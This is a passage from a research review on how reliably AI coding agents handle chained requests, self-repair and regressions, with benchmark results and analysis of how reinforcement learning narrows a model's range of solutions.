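Asking another model to review the work didn't solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and let it run tests before accepting or rejecting each one. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling wrong implementations from correct ones, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong ones, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones.

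This sample was hard because every wrong implementation came from an agent that had submitted it as finished. The agents had presumably fixed most of the obvious mistakes by then. A second check needs to catch the mistakes that remain, but the 53% result doesn't mean that models review ordinary code no better than chance.

Outside feedback helped more. In another experiment, whenever an agent failed one of the first 19 requests, it was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. The extra repairs also increased the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 points.

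More specific messages led to more repairs. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its failures in one round when the message named the failing tests and 17% when it didn't. After four rounds of the vaguer message, it had repaired 29%. After a successful repair, agents did about as well on the next request as they did on code that had been correct from the start, although the mistakes they repaired may have been the milder ones.

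The hidden tests triggered these messages, so the messages were as accurate as the tests. A person checking the work would sometimes reject correct code. In the single-conversation runs, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points.

### Shorter chains of real bug reports

BOBA-Bench's instructions are unusually thorough because a model wrote them from the tests. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) uses real bug reports instead. Its 100 chains come from 54 Python projects and contain about three related bugs each. The seven models tested fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code included the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs, but 36.5% when it included the models' own attempts instead.

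But the share of chains in which a model fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. In those chains, every earlier fix passed its tests, so the model never had to build on a failed one. The 3-point drop therefore mostly reflects the effect of building on the models' own working code instead of the developers' code, and it is small, as in BOBA-Bench. The much larger drop in the share of individual bugs fixed includes the bugs that came after a failed fix.

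If each of three bugs had an independent 58.9% chance of being fixed, a model would fix all three 20% of the time, which matches the result on the developers' code. At 36.5% per bug, it would fix all three only 5% of the time. The actual rate is 17% because failures are more common in chains that have already gone wrong.

Jin and colleagues describe two ways an earlier fix causes a later failure. In one chain, from the hardware-design project Amaranth, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug. The next bug involved two of those files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another chain, from the medical-imaging project MONAI, the developers had changed five files, but the agent changed only the two the bug report mentioned, and a later test failed.

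The second case may not be the agent's fault, since the other changes weren't requested in the report. BOBA-Bench removed similar cases, so ChainSWE's 22-point drop per bug probably overstates the effect of the agents' own mistakes.

Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next raised the share of bugs it fixed only from 36.5% to 36.9%. This casts some doubt on memory as the main reason for the better results in BOBA-Bench's single-conversation runs, though memory may matter more over 20 requests than over three.

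### Programs that grow from nothing

Passing tests doesn't show whether code will be easy to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly by having agents write programs from scratch and then extend them. One program searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that assumes Python in every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite.

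The benchmark has 36 such problems with 196 stages. Each set of instructions describes what the program should do but not how to organize the code. None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages. That rose to 28.1% without the tests from earlier stages, and to 66.8% counting only tests of behaviour the instructions describe explicitly. Most of its failures therefore came from unstated cases or errors carried over from earlier stages, rather than from the main feature.

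Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. They gave each function a weight:

weight = C × √L

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through it, and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the total weight of functions with C above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with C = 16 and 100 lines, and two functions with C = 4 and 25 lines each. Their weights are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 80%.

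Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or needlessly long-winded, rose during 75.5%. Compared with 473 Python projects written by people, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. But some of the rules for spotting verbose code were based on habits that people complain about online, and if those complaints are mostly about AI-written code, the rules would tend to flag more of it. Telling agents to write cleaner code improved their first versions, but the code then deteriorated just as fast.

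These results don't show that messy code caused the failures. The share of stages where agents got the explicitly described behaviour right fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but the later stages may be harder. Orlanski and colleagues did not have agents attempt the same late stage from clean code. BOBA-Bench made a similar comparison and found little harm from agent code that passed its tests, but its chains began with code that people had already organized. The harm from messy code might also take more than 20 requests to appear, or mainly affect the people who have to read it.

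### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches that five models had written for the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions, about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project.

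The adjustment matters because reviewers also disagree about human work. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 points below the scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

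Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests. The models had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style and convention problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

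FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades code by the standards of project maintainers. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept into their own projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission gets zero if it fails any essential requirement, and otherwise gets a weighted score for the remaining requirements. The benchmark score is an average of these scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would accept. For example, three submissions that scored 0%, 60% and 90% would average 50%, although two of the three met every essential requirement.

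Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that the agent does what a careful programmer would do even when the instructions don't mention it. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. An agent that fixes only the bug described has followed the instructions but left the program broken.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
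|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in its comparison.

The new tasks are larger as well as stricter, with developers' solutions changing 89% more lines on average, so the drop in scores between versions is not a generalization gap. The models' scores also fell unevenly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on the old version and are 28 points apart on the new one, so similar scores on the easier tasks were a poor predictor of scores on the harder ones.

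### Whether agents lack the skill or fail to check their work

The BOBA-Bench results fit quite well with the explanation that agents mostly have the programming skill but can't tell which of their submissions are wrong. Agents complete about 95% of requests that start from correct code, and their own code is a good base for further changes once it has passed the tests. They can repair some mistakes when told something is wrong, and a repaired mistake seems to do little further harm. If this explanation is right, a company could get much of the benefit of a better model by testing the program after each request.

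But checking code is also a programming skill, and it may not generalize. It includes writing tests that would expose a misunderstanding and noticing behaviour that a change might break. Developers train agents on many tasks that end after one fix and are graded by a program. Such training may give agents little practice at judging their own work and little reason to write code that later requests can build on.

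Better checking wouldn't fix everything either. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to fix more than half of its mistakes after one round, even when the message named the failing tests. Some of those tests were probably unfair, but in other cases the agent must have been unable to find or fix the problem. FrontierCode 2.0's tasks also require an agent to work out what the user would want, and a test written from the same incomplete instructions may not reveal that.

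Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by training one copy of a model on single fixes and another on chains of requests, then testing both on new projects. If the second copy made fewer unnoticed mistakes, the weakness would come at least partly from training on single fixes. None of these benchmarks includes that comparison, and none tested programmers on the same chains with no memory of earlier requests and no feedback, so nobody knows whether a person's failure rate would be below 4% per request, or how far below.

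## When fixing one bug brings back another

In Sutskever's example, a model's fix for one bug introduces a second, and its fix for the second brings back the first. Researchers can study this by measuring the chance that a round of bug-fixing corrects wrong code (the repair rate, a) and the chance that it breaks correct code (the damage rate, b). If b is high enough, repeated bug-fixing makes programs worse on average, even though the model fixes some bugs.

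### Repeated bug-fixing without memory

Wang-Lin and colleagues measured both rates on short C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They chose 20 problems with 40 submissions each, some right and some wrong, and checked each version of a program with an average of 23 hidden tests. A model received a program and a note that the program might or might not contain bugs. The version the model returned became the input for the next round, for up to 100 rounds, and the model never saw earlier versions.

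The models either rewrote the whole file or named the most important bug and replaced only the lines responsible. The table gives the rates when the models always chose their most likely output.

| Model and edit | Repair, started right | Damage, started right | Repair, started wrong | Damage, started wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one bug | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
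| Qwen2.5-7B, one bug | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

(Programs that started right have a repair rate because a model can break one and later repair it.)

Wang-Lin and colleagues also ran each combination with some randomness in the output. Damage exceeded repair in 15 of the 16 combinations, the exception being Gemini rewriting whole files that had started wrong. With randomness and whole-file edits, though, the damage and repair rates were both below 2%.

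Both models are small, and the test was harder than ordinary debugging because the prompt didn't describe what the program was supposed to do. The models had to infer its purpose from the code. They would probably do less damage if the prompt described what the user wanted.

Some runs entered endless cycles. Without randomness, a model always makes the same edit to the same program, so it repeats the same steps once it returns to an earlier version. In one run, Gemini changed "l − k + 1" to "l − k" in a line that calculated the length of a domain name, then changed it back in the next round. Each time, in its explanation, it criticized the version it was about to put in.

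Cycles were longer and more common when the models fixed one bug at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting the whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, while a single edit may need a second edit elsewhere to compensate. Some cycles passed only through correct versions, which wastes effort but does no harm, while others alternated between correct and incorrect versions.

### What the two rates predict

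Gemini's rates for one-bug edits to programs that started right were a = 0.062 and b = 0.293. Let pₜ be the share of programs that are right after t rounds. Then:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − b) × pₜ + a × (1 − pₜ)

The first term counts right programs that survive the round, and the second counts wrong programs that the model repairs. If every program starts right, 71% are right after one round. After two rounds the share is 0.707 × 0.707 + 0.062 × 0.293, or 52%, nearly all of which were never broken. After five rounds it is 27%. It eventually settles at the level where repairs and damage cancel out:

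long-run share = a / (a + b) = 0.062 / 0.355, or about 17%

This level doesn't depend on how many programs were right at the start. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for models that reconsider their answers. They tested it on eight older models, including GPT-4 Turbo, by asking each question again for five rounds and showing the model only its last answer. Rates measured in a single round predicted later accuracy well.

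Another round of review helps only while the share of correct programs is below a / (a + b), where a is the repair rate and b is the damage rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that most of a strong model's answers start out correct, so even a small damage rate can cancel a much larger repair rate. If 95% of answers are correct and a review breaks 1% of those, it must repair 19% of the wrong ones to break even.

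The two-state model assumes fixed repair and damage rates, but Gemini's one-bug edits repaired only 2.3% of programs that started wrong. Together with the 26.1% damage rate, that gives a long-run share of working programs of about 8% instead of 17%. The model also treats all wrong programs alike, although some are one small edit from working and others have almost no chance of being fixed.

The two-state model can't explain the cycles either. Under it, a correct program has only a 0.5% chance (0.293 × 0.062 × 0.293) of being broken, repaired and broken again in the next three rounds. Real cycles occur because the same text triggers the same edit. Other runs stop changing, for example when the AI model reports no bugs.

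### An internal signal for "buggy code"

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for the source of the unnecessary fixes inside Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug and kept the cases where its confidence was at least 90%. Then they averaged the model's internal activity separately for the programs it labeled buggy and those it labeled correct, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in that activity that they could strengthen or weaken while the model ran.

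Weakening the signal stopped the model from editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the wrong ones. Strengthening the signal made the model more likely to edit, but the model also tried to replace lines that weren't in the program, which ended some runs early. In one demonstration, the model reported a fault in a correct program that prints "Hello, World!" when the signal was strengthened, and accepted a program that prints the misspelled "Hello, Word!" when it was weakened.

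The signal therefore tracks whether the model treats the code as buggy, rightly or wrongly. Turning it down reduces both damage and repairs, so it doesn't improve the model's ability to tell buggy code from correct code. This experiment doesn't show whether larger models have a similar signal.

### Repair guided by a security checker

Models usually get more help than this. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied infrastructure code, which tells a cloud provider what servers, storage and permissions to set up. A program called Checkov tested each file against security rules and reported failures to the model, which had up to five chances to repair them. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, from 2024.

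How often a repair broke something depends on how one counts regressions. Under the loose count, a regression is any case where a rule passes somewhere in one round and fails somewhere in the next, which happened in 13.8% of 5,968 runs. But if a file creates two storage buckets and encrypts only one, the encryption rule passes for one and fails for the other, so this would count as a regression even if the next version were identical.

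The strict count requires a rule to pass everywhere and then fail everywhere, which happened in 3.3% of runs. It misses real damage, such as a repair that removes encryption from one of two encrypted buckets. The true figure probably lies between the strict and loose counts. Both look low partly because at least a quarter of the runs had no pair of consecutive rounds to compare. Among the pairs Agyekum and Santos could compare, 24.8% had a regression by the loose count and 5.2% by the strict one.

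The model later corrected 36.6% of the regressions in the loose count and 44.0% of those in the strict count, usually in the next round. Agyekum and Santos also report that 28.5% of runs had an oscillating rule, meaning one that passed, failed and passed again, or the reverse. This seems inconsistent with the 13.8% figure, since every oscillation includes a pass turning into a failure. The oscillation count presumably includes changes that the comparison of consecutive rounds left out.

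Most regressions came with large rewrites. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps, and 79% of the steps with a regression added, removed or replaced whole components. When a model rebuilds a component to fix one setting, it can easily lose another setting that was already correct.

Even so, repair helped overall. The average share of rules passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four rounds, then slipped to 82.6% after the fifth. These averages cover different sets of files because finished runs drop out. Unlike the models in the C++ experiment, these models received feedback from an outside check on what was wrong.

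### Whether repairs converge in practice

In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) had better results with the coding tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. The tools built five web applications from scratch, three times each, mainly using Claude Sonnet 3.5. After each round, the researchers checked all the requirements, gave the tool a list of every problem and told it to change nothing else. Every project passed after an average of one or two corrective rounds.

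Marceca and colleagues say that the tools seldom introduced regressions, but their results appear to show 12 in about 68 corrective rounds, all in two of the five applications. Roughly one regression every six rounds isn't especially rare. The regressions did little lasting harm because someone rechecked everything and reported what had broken.

People who can't do that checking may get stuck. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, analyzed public accounts of people using AI tools, 13 of which involved writing code. In eight of those 13, a corrected fault returned, a fix damaged something else, the tool changed things nobody had asked it to change, or the user gave up and started again. Four accounts included a fault that returned after being corrected.

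In one of them, a development manager asked for icons in a file browser. The icons didn't appear and the file preview stopped working. The repair restored the preview but removed the line numbers. These cases show that the problem occurs in real projects, but not how often. Sato chose accounts that described revisions in detail, and people may be more likely to write about trouble.

### Why the first bug comes back

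The C++ experiment suggests two explanations. The models had no record of past versions, so they couldn't detect that they were undoing an earlier change. They also tended to report faults in working code. Neither explanation fits Sutskever's example well, because the programmer in it points out real bugs within one conversation.

Models break working code even when they can see the earlier versions. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 short Python tasks, each followed by seven more requests in the same conversation. The requests included rejecting invalid input, accepting numbers written as text, and storing results for reuse. After each reply, they reran the tests for the original task.

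Every model got worse. GPT-4o passed 90.2% of the original tests at the start and 72.4% at the end, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the models broke some behaviour that had worked, and they rarely restored it later.

Ma and colleagues labelled 384 failures by hand. They attributed 55.7% to a conflict between new code and earlier requirements, and only 21.1% to forgetting or partly forgetting those requirements. The most common conflict was a new input check that rejected input the original task allowed. The requirements were usually compatible, but the model had met the new one in a way that broke the old one.

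This explanation fits Sutskever's example better. If two behaviours depend on the same lines of code, a model that considers only the latest complaint may keep switching between a version that satisfies one and a version that satisfies the other. Agyekum and Santos suspect that something similar happens with permission rules, which oscillated the most. But Ma and colleagues used the same follow-up requests for every task, and some of them are likely to create conflicts, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary conversations. The models tested are also old, and were adding features rather than fixing bugs.

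### Losing track over a long conversation

Models also do worse when a user reveals a task gradually, even if nothing in it conflicts. Sato reports that Laban and colleagues (2025) measured an average drop of 39% compared with giving the full instructions at once. They attributed most of it to less reliable performance and only a little to a loss of ability.

The gap persists in newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used 627 tasks from the same test. With partial instead of full instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points on a 100-point scale, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok scored highest with full instructions, but Luna's score fell less, so a good score on complete requests was a poor predictor of how well a model handled partial ones.

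One possible cause is that a model relies on its own earlier mistakes. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes mathematics conversations in which a model invents a missing detail and carries it through to a wrong answer. Scores partly recovered when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies.

Removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation usually made its code worse. Li and colleagues replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score over all tasks rose by 2.7 points, but the score on coding tasks fell by 13.3. Earlier replies presumably contain useful work as well as mistakes, and a model has to redo that work if it can't see it. Clearing the conversation to fix a returning bug is therefore risky.

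The models do better on the same tasks with full instructions, so these losses don't seem to reflect a missing skill. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the loss by having a separate component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) describes training small models to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to the complete one, after which they reached 92% to 100% of their performance with full instructions. So at least part of this weakness comes from how models are trained, and developers can fix that part without making the models larger.

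### Using tests to protect earlier fixes

A test for the first bug would catch its return. In the two-state model, a test that rejects every harmful edit reduces b to zero, and the share of correct programs then rises towards 100%. With a = 0.062, if all the programs started wrong, 72% would be correct after 20 rounds. Real programs would probably do worse, because those still wrong after several rounds tend to be the hardest to repair.

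Ma and colleagues reran the original tests after each reply. If the model had broken something, they gave it the last working version of its code and one chance to try again. They compared this method with reminding the model of all earlier requirements before each request.

| Model and method | Tests passed at start | Tests passed at end | Tasks with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no help | 87.6% | 75.8% | 43.2% |
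| DeepSeek-V3, reminder | 91.2% | 80.1% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, tests and retry | 91.1% | 87.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no help | 76.1% | 31.6% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminder | 76.1% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tests and retry | 76.1% | 47.3% | 54.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 lost 11.8 points without help and 11.1 with reminders, so most of the apparent benefit of reminders came from a higher starting score. With tests and a retry, it lost only 3.2 points. This supports the view that forgetting is a smaller problem than the model's failure to notice the damage. But the researchers used the same tests to trigger retries and to score the result, which favours this method. A user's own tests would miss some of the damage.

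Running the right tests is harder in a large project, where a full run can take too long. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) introduces a tool that maps each part of a program to the tests that depend on it. An agent can look up which tests its change might break, run them and fix any failures before submitting. The researchers tried the tool on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware.

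| Setup | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one test | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.08% | 30.2% | 31% |
| Instructions to write tests first | 9.94% | 33.3% | 31% |
| Instructions and test map | 1.82% | 33.3% | 29% |

With the map, the agent broke 155 tests instead of 562, but the share of patches that broke something did not fall. Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests, and so for nearly all of the 70% fall in the rate of broken tests that Alonso and colleagues emphasize. On one task, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. On the other, the agent broke all 80 tests without the map and submitted no patch when it had the map.

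The rise from test-first instructions alone is fragile for the same reason, since a few patches that broke every test can outweigh all the others. The map may prevent some of the worst failures, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes regressions less frequent. Each task ended after one patch, so Alonso and colleagues did not test whether the map keeps an agent from undoing its earlier fixes.

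### Evidence from current models

In July 2026, Sato ran a small test of two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5, that kept the conversation history. He asked each model to write a shopping-cart program and to store all prices as whole cents. He then asked for an unrelated feature and had the model print the whole program. The program still stored prices as whole cents in all 15 trials he could judge. It also did so in all eight usable trials of a version in which he asked the model to reorganize the code.

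With so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% in the first version and 31% in the second. The programs were also only 40 to 100 lines long, and the model had received the rule two messages earlier. The trials show that current models can keep following a clear instruction through a short conversation, which is easier than fixing two bugs that affect each other.

In BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta tested current agents on much longer series of requests, but these were new requests rather than complaints about the last fix. A direct test of Sutskever's example would stay in one conversation, point out each new bug and check whether the previous one had returned. A search found no such test of 2026 frontier models, so it is unclear how often they still bring back an earlier bug.

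## Measuring whether reinforcement learning reduces the range of solutions

A model that keeps returning to a failed fix may have few other fixes to try, which would fit Sutskever's suggestion that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) strengthens solutions that a model already tends to produce, so it can raise accuracy while reducing the number of ways the model solves a problem. Researchers still disagree about how much RLVR narrows a model's range of solutions and whether it teaches the model anything new.

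### How training favours familiar solutions

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

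GRPO makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. This is a policy-gradient update, where the "policy" is the model's probabilities of producing each answer. If the attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem produces no update.

The advantage doesn't depend on how the model reached a right answer. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that a model gets the maximum score whether it always uses the same correct solution or uses every correct solution equally often. The solutions the model happens to try during training determine which of these it ends up doing.

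Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, using algebra in 80% of its correct solutions and working backwards from the result in the other 20%. In ten attempts it will produce, on average, four algebraic solutions, one backwards solution and five wrong answers. The average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. The total advantage is therefore +4 for algebra, +1 for working backwards and −5 for wrong answers.

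Suppose also that each unit of push multiplies an outcome's weight by about 1.105 (e^0.1), after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. If every group contains exactly the average mix of attempts, the model changes like this:

| Updates | Algebra | Working backwards | Wrong | Backwards as a share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 59% | 11% | 30% | 16% |
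| 2 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| 5 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The model now solves the problem 96% of the time instead of 50%, but it has nearly stopped working backwards, even though that approach never gave a wrong answer. Algebra became dominant because the model had tried it more often, so training reinforced it more.

Lochab and colleagues give a formula for the drift. If a model uses two correct approaches with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected effect of one update is

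change in log(π₁/π₂) = η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a right answer and K is the number of attempts. In the example this is 0.1 × 1 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the ratio of algebra to working backwards rises from 4 to 5.4. A larger gap between the two approaches makes the next change larger too, unless the advantage has shrunk. The drift stops once the model makes no mistakes, but nothing then brings the rarer approach back.

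The mix of solutions varies between real groups, and about 35% of groups of ten would contain no backwards solution. In a toy experiment, Lochab and colleagues started with three equally likely correct outputs. GRPO still settled on one of them, and chance determined which.

A model can stop solving some problems altogether in a similar way. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) calculates how often a group of eight attempts contains no right answer. This happens 43% of the time for a problem that the model solves in 10% of attempts, 92% at a 1% success rate, and 98% at 0.2%. Those groups produce no update, but updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare solution even rarer. In theory, training that took every possible attempt into account would strengthen even the rarest correct solution, so Zhou attributes the loss to small groups.

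### The pass@k test

If RLVR only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get enough attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the base model had a 92% chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts.

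Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts, on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on questions with pictures gave similar results.

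In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Training also increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods make models more efficient without giving them new ways to reason. They found that a base model assigned high probability to its trained version's solutions, though they checked only two problems. Adding more randomness to a trained model's output didn't close the gap. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's solutions, beat its base at every number of attempts.

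For most users, the gain on single attempts matters more than the loss at 256 attempts, unless a program can pick out the right answer.

### Lucky guesses and wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. A base model that produces more varied wrong answers could therefore get a high pass@k score without solving more problems.

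Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model depended more on luck. The pattern also appeared on programming problems, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

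Wen, Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter score in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Their score, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR, using a smaller model to judge the reasoning. The model scored higher after RLVR at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

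They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose the model reasons soundly in half its attempts, and that sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.6. Attempts with sound reasoning average 0.9, so their advantage is positive on average, while attempts with faulty reasoning average 0.3, so theirs is negative. GRPO therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

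The two findings are partly compatible, because RLVR may remove both lucky guesses and some rare but sound solutions. How much it removes of each would depend on the benchmark and on how strictly the reasoning is judged. Wen and colleagues relied on a model's judgments, which they confirmed with some manual checks, while Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems. Neither score measures how many different approaches a model has left, because one sound solution is enough for full credit.

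### Whether models also gain new solutions

Another objection is that the early experiments trained on a single subject and stopped too soon for models to discover anything. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems that its base model could not.

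Longer training alone can make the loss worse. For Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model went through about 7,500 problems 20 times. The figures below are averages over two harder benchmarks:

| Passes through the problems | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

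The last fifteen training passes added almost nothing to single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. By the end, the model solved 64% of its training problems on at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. Its accuracy on those problems can barely improve, but each update on them can still make the model more likely to repeat its most common solution.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Training made some of them solvable, but the model lost a larger number of problems that it used to solve. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model learned nothing. (Some of the apparent gains must be luck, since a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem would fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time.)

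Yuan and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO can't learn from such groups, so they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes those answers less likely and others more likely. On harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

Cai and colleagues tried to make unsolved problems useful for training. In each of three rounds, a model attempted every problem 256 times, which showed how hard each one was for it. The model then imitated a stronger model's written solutions to 20 problems, ten that it could solve only after dozens of attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve. Finally, it trained with GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty.

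These averages cover AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of easier competition problems. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256:

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7% / 65.1% | 26.6% / 66.3% | 30.1% / 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% / 53.6% | 8.0% / 48.6% | 26.5% / 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% / 42.4% | 19.8% / 56.6% | 13.7% / 59.4% |
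| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.1% / 49.0% | 5.2% / 34.0% | 7.4% / 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6.2% / 35.0% | 4.5% / 36.9% | 9.8% / 40.8% |

The curriculum raised both scores for every model. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, 538 problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts before training, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. That would have left 312 unsolved, but the final count was 350, so the models must also have failed on 38 problems that they used to solve.

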